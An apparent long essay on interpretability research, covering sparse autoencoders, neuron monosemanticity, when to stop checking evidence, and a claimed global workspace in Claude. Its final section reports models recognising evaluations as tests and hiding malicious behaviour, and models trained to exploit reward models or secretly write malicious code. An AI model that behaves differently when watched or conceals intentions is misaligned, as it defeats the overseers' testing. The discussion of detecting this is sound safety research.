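$$n \geq C\,k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

where $C$ is a moderate constant. With 32,000 features and 20 active at a time, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 150, so the 768 numbers in an activation of GPT-2 small might well be enough. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses this theory to argue that sparse coding can extract separate features from a network's activations.

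The formula applies when the directions are already known, but an SAE also has to learn them. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, SAEs missed most of the planted features. Researchers adopted SAEs without much direct measurement of this kind. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues noted that the suggestion that SAEs produce features with single meanings still lacked a quantitative comparison to support it. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers had labelled "God", which could also activate on vaguely religious text or on text with no logical connection to God.

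### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. If SAEs do find them, a big enough SAE should find the whole list, and a bigger one should add no new features.

To check whether a smaller SAE was complete, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into it one at a time. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, so the same information was counted twice. About a third of the larger SAE's features were new.

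To check whether features break down, they trained a second SAE on the first one's learned directions. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is weaker evidence than the first test, because an SAE breaks down whatever it receives, whether or not the network uses the parts. But either result is a problem for anyone who wants to say how many features a model has. A larger dictionary acts like a map with a bigger scale, and the researcher picks the scale. (Different random seeds also give different features, as Paulo and Belrose found.)

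Leask and colleagues' results count against SAEs as a way to find natural units, but they don't rule out that such units exist and that another method could find them.

### Curves, and rules that are stored nowhere

In the 2024 post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, the first author of Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study, questioned whether networks have natural units of meaning. Researchers have good evidence for a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent everything as directions, each with a single meaning. Smith objects that researchers tend to treat evidence for the weak hypothesis as evidence for the strong one.

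One of his examples comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may play as if it thinks it should get its queen out early. That description is accurate and helps an opponent predict its play, but no line of the program tells it to do so. The tendency arises from everything else the program does. If a language model's tendency to deceive were like this, researchers could correctly identify every feature in the model and find none for deception.

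Other researchers have found that networks store some concepts in forms other than single directions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They intervened on the circles while models answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and concluded that the models use the circles for the calculation. Karkada and colleagues later predicted the circles from text statistics, but that prediction alone doesn't show that models use them.

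*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, the AI startup where Cammarata works, describes a simpler case. Goodfire's researchers trained a network to predict the next image of a toy car in a valley, and found that the car's positions lie along a curve in activation space. Moving an activation along the curve made the predicted car roll smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the images became garbled, and the car sometimes jumped to another part of the hill.

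An SAE splits such a curve among many features. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE needed 23 features to rebuild it, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Proper names and places containing the syllable 'tor' or 'kor'", and one about legal terms for the parties in a case. Many of the labels describe some part of the curve fairly well, but a reader of the list would not guess that the curve is about rhyme.

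These cases refute the simplest form of the strong hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction. The natural units could still be small groups of directions, since a circle fits inside a plane, which two directions define. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, favours something like this for the residual stream. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he expects researchers to need a different tool for each part of a network, and considers MLP neurons fairly tractable already.

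### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026 and called it a working hypothesis. After looking again at the pictures that activate neuron 4e:55, he concluded that it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

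He also withdraws the car-and-dog circuit. He writes that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to encode the car, and that he doesn't know of another published circuit of this kind.

His alternative explanation, recursive generalisation, is that a neuron starts training with one meaning and then gains related ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step makes sense.

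The most impressive evidence in the essay comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with more recent architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. The change added no neurons, so it shouldn't have helped if the network had mixed unrelated features because it had too few. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than for mixtures of unrelated things.

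His figures for language models are more tentative. Neurons in many recent models can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata counts each end, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In 2023, his team at OpenAI had put that figure at 1.7%.

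### Why 1.7% and 70% measure different things

Sampling error can't account for much of this increase, because with 500 neurons the 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The criteria could account for more of it.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains the neuron | GPT-4, from text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron | Cammarata and colleagues, with modern AI tools |
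| What they count | Whole neurons | Neurons in GPT-2 XL, poles in Qwen3-32B |
| What a neuron must do to pass | Fit a short label that predicts more than half the variance in its activations | Have one main job or meaning |
| Related offshoots | Lower the score unless the label covers them | Compatible with one main job |

The 2023 figure corresponds to 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a neuron counted if GPT-4's explanation captured over 50% of the variance, which is equivalent to a correlation score of about 0.71 or higher on OpenAI's measure. The "do it yourself" neuron shows how a neuron could fail in 2023 and pass in 2026. A label that mentioned only the letters "iy" would predict no activation at "do it yourself", so the correlation would be low, but Cammarata would regard the phrase as an offshoot of the neuron's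 single function.

Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen figure depends on the threshold, especially on how many weak activations are included. Neurons tend to respond weakly to things related to their main subject. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. Counting a neuron's positive and negative ends separately also raises the success rate, because a neuron with unrelated functions at the two ends counts as two successes.

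In *I Can See Everything*, a largely favourable commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that nobody has measured a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%. Researchers could easily set up a fair comparison by scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure, or by having people apply the 2026 criterion to GPT-4's old evidence. The first test would show how much the explanations have improved, and the second how much the standard has loosened.

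### How loosely "one job" may be defined

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, his main reason is that Cammarata uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata writes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation, and that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with grouped meanings. He may be right, but almost any two things have something in common, so a researcher who accepts both statements could never conclude that a neuron mixes unrelated things. The researcher could always group the meanings or assume that a good explanation hasn't been found yet.

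This worry does not apply to some of his examples. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters and digits. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. He had a definite guess about what the strings would contain, and decoding them could have proved it wrong.

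The V shape is harder to assess. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This differs from claiming that the neuron detects V shapes wherever they occur. Researchers could distinguish these claims by varying object and shape independently.

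| Image | If it detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars | If it detects V-shaped cats and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car with a V shape | High | High | High |
| Cat or car with a rounded outline | Low | High | Low |
| Other object with a V shape | High | Low | Low |

The responses to pool tables and flames favour the first column, but their strength also matters. If a pool table activates the neuron only a tenth as much as a cat does, the V shape alone explains little of what the neuron does.

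### Tests of the neurons' roles

On 10 November 2026, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata published a companion paper with more systematic tests, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. They examined what a neuron does in the network before checking whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output, then used this to sort its activity into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

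This definition is less open to Nanda's complaint because it depends on measured effects. The researchers also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations at every step raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower its typical probability for the correct next token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This supports concentrating on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. But because loss is an average, it can hide a few cases where weak activations matter a great deal, and safety researchers worry most about rare cases.

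Agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the passages the judge picks out can still be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge mislabels 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out nearly 5,000. Random text also contains few near misses, so it rarely exposes a description that is too broad. In 2023, for example, the label "years 2000 and 2001" could score well for a neuron that responded only to "2000".

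The team also ran two more demanding tests. In the first, they removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and repaired 73% of the damage that this method could fix. In the second, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description would probably not have made this possible, but one that covers only one of a neuron's modes might have.

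In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition because a neuron has one fixed list of output numbers, $\mathbf{w}$, and adds $a\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream when its activation is $a$. If it served two unrelated concepts by writing both, $\mathbf{w}$ would have to contain both, and every strong activation would add the two together, which Shone and Dunlap rarely saw.

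A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but has a single function when judged by its output. Both descriptions are correct, so an auditor would want to know which one a published percentage is based on.

### Understanding neurons without understanding the network

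Nanda also doubts that understanding individual neurons would fully explain a network. The Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, might form part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and even more larger groups. Most pairs presumably never interact, but a list of each neuron's meaning doesn't show which ones do.

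Cammarata answers that understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception, because each explained neuron constrains the rest. He labels the strongest version of this hope "highly speculative". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. The same article reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

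Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because identifying a neuron's main function is a small part of explaining how the network uses it. For example, in Shone and Dunlap's work on facts, the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represented related concepts, but making the model get the fact wrong generally required changing many of them.

### What would happen to claims based on sparse autoencoders

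The findings affect some claims about SAE features much more than others.

| If this is true | Claims in trouble | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs of different sizes divide activations differently | "The model has a million features"; "there is no feature for fraud, so the model doesn't represent fraud" | "This direction predicts refusals" |
| Many concepts lie on curves | "This direction is the model's concept of a month" | "These directions together cover the months" |
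| Neurons mostly have one job | "Researchers need an SAE to make sense of an MLP layer" | Claims about the residual stream |
| Neurons often mix unrelated features | "This neuron only does one thing" | The case for using SAEs, though not the accuracy of any particular one |

Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. They had also traced circuits through neurons directly. If neurons are also about as easy to understand, researchers who study MLP layers could drop the SAE and the assumptions it requires.

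Clean neurons would make superposition in the residual stream more likely. GPT-2 XL has 192 neurons for each of the 1,600 dimensions of the residual stream they write to. If even a hundredth of those neurons write distinct meanings, the stream has to carry about 3,000 meanings in 1,600 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Cammarata's argument is about whether neurons mix unrelated things, so it is no reason to abandon SAEs trained on the residual stream, although the objections about size and curvature still apply to them.

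### Separating superposition from recursive generalisation

Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation they share one because the network treats them as similar. Researchers could test these explanations by training the same network several times from different random seeds and checking whether the same things share a neuron each time.

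If a network with 1,000 concepts paired them at random, a given pair would reappear in the next network about once in 999 attempts. A recurrence rate of even 10% would therefore rule out arbitrary pairing, but not superposition, because *Toy Models of Superposition* found that the arrangement of features depends partly on which ones occur together. To test for superposition, the researchers would need a control group of pairs of dissimilar concepts that occur together as rarely as the similar ones. Recursive generalisation predicts that the similar pairs will recur much more often than the controls, while superposition predicts little difference between the two groups.

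Researchers would have to measure similarity without using the networks under test, for instance by asking people to rate how similar the pairs are before anyone has looked at a neuron. Otherwise someone could always find a V shape afterwards.

The test may be hard to run on whole neurons. An earlier paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models. This counts against the view that neurons are a network's natural units. Networks could still share most of their concepts but divide them among neurons differently, so the test should follow pairs of concepts.

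The order in which a neuron gains features during training is evidence of recursive generalisation only if each new feature resembles those already there. Cammarata saw offshoots appear one after another, but a network could also add unrelated features to a neuron in sequence. So this test also needs an independent measure of similarity.

Researchers could also repeat the 2022 experiment without its most restrictive assumption. They would create families of related features that share parts, along with some independent features, and then train networks with too few neurons for all of them. A network that merged the families into broader concepts and dropped some independent features would be doing what Cammarata describes. A network that paired independent features when related ones were available would be using superposition. A network might well do both, and the researchers could then measure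 how the balance changes as they remove neurons.

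## How to decide when checking can stop

A team that compared superposition with recursive generalisation would have to trust people's ratings of which concepts are similar. It could check the ratings with a second group, but then it would have to trust that group. In *The Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) explain that any decision to stop looks arbitrary because a reason for stopping at a particular claim would continue the chain of reasons.

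That chapter opens the two philosophers' book, *Fading Foundations*. In the rest of the book, they answer that when support is probabilistic, an assumption far down the chain may affect the claim so little that it hardly matters whether anyone has checked it.

### How much a distant assumption can matter

Suppose a claim has probability $a$ if its support is true and $b$ if its support is false. Then

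$$P(\text{claim}) = a\,P(\text{support}) + b\,\big(1 - P(\text{support})\big) = b + (a - b)\,P(\text{support})$$

With $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.2, the support can change the claim's probability by at most 0.7. If the support depends on another assumption in the same way, that assumption can change the claim's probability by at most 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. An assumption $n$ links away can change it by at most $0.7^n$, which is about 0.17 at five links and 0.03 at ten.

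The table compares this chain with a tighter one, in which $a$ = 0.97 and $b$ = 0.02. Each cell gives the claim's probability if the distant assumption is false, then if it is true.

| Links away | Looser chain | Tighter chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.55, 0.72 | 0.09, 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.16, 0.76 |

In the looser chain, being completely wrong about the tenth assumption barely changes the claim's probability. In the tighter chain, it still changes that probability by 0.60, and the effect would take about 70 links to shrink to 0.03. Stopping early is therefore safe only if the claim would remain fairly probable without the support of the unchecked assumption. The claim that GPT-2 small's Name Movers copy names depends only loosely on path patching, because a test of the weights also supports it. The claim that an SAE has found all of a model's features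 would be very unlikely if the SAE tended to miss rare ones.

Links can also differ in strength, and the total effect is the product of the differences $a - b$ along the chain. If one of the ten links in the tighter chain had a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.95, the effect of the last assumption would fall from 0.60 to 0.06. One piece of independent evidence near the claim can therefore help more than a long series of checks further down. But if each link is tighter than the one before, the effect may never fade to zero. With differences of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, it never falls below one half.

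The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that an endless chain of merely probable claims would reduce the first one's probability to zero, because every link multiplies it by a number below 1. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that he left out $b$, the chance that a claim is true even though its support is false. With $b$ included, an endless version of the looser chain gives the claim a probability of

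$$\frac{b}{1 - a + b} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.67$$

whatever lies at the far end. This answers Lewis, but 0.67 is a poor score for a scientific claim, and adding more links of the same kind won't improve it.

The calculation also assumes that a distant assumption affects the claim only through the links in between, but many assumptions in interpretability affect a claim by more than one route. A probe, a steering experiment and an SAE may all assume that features are directions, so that assumption can be ten links from the claim on one branch of the argument and one link away on another. Its effect depends on the route with the fewest links and the strongest dependence between them, so a researcher should look for assumptions that appear more than once and check those early.

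A sceptic can object that $a$ and $b$ need support too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that anyone may question these numbers, but point out that people can measure them. In their example, a laboratory can use counts to find the probability that a bacterium has a trait, given that its mother had or lacked it. Interpretability researchers could similarly count how often a type of claim is true in networks with planted mechanisms, both when a given assumption holds and when it fails.

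Without such counts, $a$ and $b$ are guesses, so it is better to give a range for each than a single number. If $a$ is between 0.85 and 0.95 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 throughout the chain, an assumption ten links away could change the claim's probability by as much as 0.20, and that probability could settle anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86. The sceptic is right that this uncertainty matters. The remedy is to study the links nearest the claim, where better estimates make the most difference.

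### When another check is worth its cost

A check has practical value only if some possible result would change what somebody does. Suppose a team will act on a claim if its probability is at least 0.6, and in the looser chain its probability is 0.67. Finding that the assumption five links away is false would lower it to 0.55, and the team would not act. Finding that the assumption ten links away is false would lower it only to 0.65, and the team would still act. In the tighter chain, the probability would settle at 0.40, but confirming an assumption even ten links away would raise it to 0.76, enough for the team to act.

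The check must also be worth what it costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is false, $d$ the chance that the check reveals this, and $L$ the loss from acting on a false claim. Let $f$ be the chance of a false alarm about a true claim, $D$ the loss from the needless delay, and $c$ the cost of the check. If the team always acts on the result, the check is worth

$$p\,d\,L - (1 - p)\,f\,D - c$$

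This example uses a claim with a 5% chance of being false and a check that catches 40% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Running the check counts as a loss of 5 units. The losses below are only illustrative.

| | Claim made from curiosity | Claim used to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if people act on a false claim | 20 | 1,000 |
| Loss from a needless delay | 1 | 20 |
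| Value of the check | −4.7 | +13.1 |

Evidence that is enough to publish a paper may not be enough to release a model. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small picks a name can publish and let others find the mistakes. If a developer later uses the same kind of claim to argue that a model is safe, the developer can't rely on the researcher's decision to stop checking, because the researcher was weighing much smaller losses. If the developer would release the model whatever the check found, the check is worth −5 to that decision, although other people may still learn from it.

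The decision also depends on who does the calculation. A developer pays for the check and the delay, but other people may suffer most of the harm from a bad release. If the developer bore only a tenth of the 1,000 units of harm, the check would be worth −4.9 to the developer and +13.1 to everyone combined. This is a good reason not to let the people who made the claim decide alone when to stop checking.

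### Keeping a stopping point open to revision

Reporting rules such as Lin and Liu's five-part disclosure rule show readers where an author stopped checking. Readers also need to know if someone later finds that the author stopped too soon, and a published paper is a poor place to record this. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared because they used different experimental methods. Until then, someone who read only one of the two papers had little reason to doubt it.

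Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep adding to the record of a study after publication. On a shared platform, they could post failed replications, small extensions, partial results and criticisms that would not fill a paper. Much of this information is now in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. One example is the shared random seed that Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose about.

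Lan and colleagues also propose source-based auditing, which records the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims that each claim depends on. This record would help most when an assumption fails, as one did with the subspace patching illusion, because researchers could look up every claim that relied on it and reopen those with no other support. The record would also show which assumptions recur throughout the field, and the probability calculation handles these worst.

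Other fields have comparable standards. Biologists list the minimum information that a report on a microarray experiment must contain, and medical researchers use a framework called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence. Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to develop from disputes on the platform and to remain open to change. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and they say nobody should trust the system itself until people have tested it. Barez and colleagues have since proposed an evaluation framework with five dimensions, so the field may soon have several standards.

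The platform would need many people to do work that currently earns little credit, and Lan and colleagues admit it would be less useful without them. Replications that rerun the original code take little effort and can expose a bug or a lucky sample, but only a replication with a different method can test the original method's assumptions.

### The claim that Claude has a global workspace

A recent claim from Anthropic is a good test of these ideas because it is ambitious and comes with an unusual amount of evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that work in a similar way to the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately and outside awareness, and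 a piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a tiny change in the activation at one token position would change the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

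$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears among these tokens in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

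Each token therefore has its own direction in activation space. The researchers define the J-space as all the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. They then tested whether this small part does what a workspace should do.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report what the workspace contains | Ask it to think of, say, a sport, then swap in another | The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part of the concept, and in 5% when they swapped the rest |
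| The model reasons with it | Swap the unstated middle step in 90 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 61% of trials for the J-space part, and in 28% for the rest |
| Many processes can read it | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Routine processing doesn't need it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Asked for an author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo; asked to continue the passage, it wrote Spanish |

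Several of these experiments include good controls. For the two-step questions, the researchers found the representation of each middle step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. When they stopped the remainder from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%. They also considered whether the direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the animal and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap worked about 17% earlier in the network.

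Another experiment located the start of the workspace without the lens. The researchers blended the input representations of two countries, such as France and China, in a sentence. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. A little over a third of the way through the network, it began to jump to one country or the other. The lens starts to give meaningful words at about the same depth.

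### What the workspace tests leave open

Some of the evidence follows partly from how the researchers built the lens. The lens selects directions for their average effect on what the model says, so we would expect them to change the model's answers more than other directions of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this for verbal reports. A strict control would use directions that affect the last layer just as strongly but don't correspond to words. But how the lens was built doesn't explain the Spanish passage, where the same swap changed the author but not the language of the continuation.

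The separation between reasoning and routine processing also depends on how researchers classify the tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero at the highest setting, while multiple-choice exam questions and sentiment classification were essentially unaffected. But Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse on trivia questions, many of which seem to need only a single fact. Elsewhere, they give one-step recall as an example of processing that doesn't need the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing could be defined as whatever works without the J-space. Under that definition, no result could contradict the claim that automatic processing doesn't need it. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify the tasks before seeing the results.

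The type of answer might explain part of the pattern, since most of the unaffected tasks ask the model to choose or copy an answer and most of the affected ones ask it to produce one. Mathematics problems count against this explanation, because the model did much better on them when it could write out its working than when it had to give the answer directly. This difference would be expected if writing out the intermediate steps meant the model no longer had to hold them internally.

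A failed swap is hard to interpret because the lens is incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximation of the model's underlying workspace. Swaps of number words often failed, and the researchers say the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. This is Duhem's problem again, because a defender of the workspace could blame the lens for any failure unless the researchers say beforehand which failures would count against the workspace.

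Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude is organised like a brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and information in a transformer passes from layer to layer instead of circulating in loops. Most of their results come from Sonnet 4.5, and they repeated the main ones only on two other Claude models, so other companies' models could be different.

They also let outsiders question the work before it was finished. For its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited responses from several experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their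 questions. They marked the passages of their commentary that discuss findings made after their first draft.

This resembles continuous reviewing on a small scale, except that the company being reviewed chose the reviewers. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its weights, but they can apply the lens to open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It also warns that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The warning is useful because Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for a general audience, begins by comparing the workspace with the part of a reader's mental activity that the reader can consciously access.

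A researcher can reasonably stop checking whether J-lens swaps change Sonnet 4.5's answers to questions like these. The broader claim that the J-space is the model's workspace needs the stricter control, tasks classified in advance, and tests on models from other developers.

### What a clean reading is worth before a release

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens for safety testing. During some evaluations, it produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. Removing the corresponding representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had otherwise missed. A developer could act on this finding even if the workspace theory were wrong, because the misbehaviour can be observed directly. The developer would still have to check that the intervention hadn't caused the misbehaviour, as with steering Sonnet 4.5 away from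 awareness of being tested.

Relying on the lens is much riskier when it finds nothing. The conclusion that a model has no hidden intention depends heavily on the lens being able to reveal one, and the lens could miss an intention involving concepts that lie outside the J-space or don't correspond to single tokens.

The direct evidence comes from two models that researchers trained to misbehave. In one, which tried to please flawed reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but a lens that revealed only 22% of hidden intentions would still succeed on both models about one time in 20. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden intention. If the lens detects 22% of hidden intentions and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers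 that chance only to about 4%.

A larger test could make a clean reading much stronger evidence. Researchers could plant different intentions in 30 models, mix them with harmless ones, and give the lens readings to people who don't know which models are which. If those people identified all 30 without a false alarm, the detection rate for intentions of this kind would probably be above 90%. A clean reading would then lower a 5% chance that a model has such an intention to about 0.5%. After that result, the developer could stop measuring how well the lens detects planted intentions and use the remaining time to study whether intentions that arise by accident look the same.
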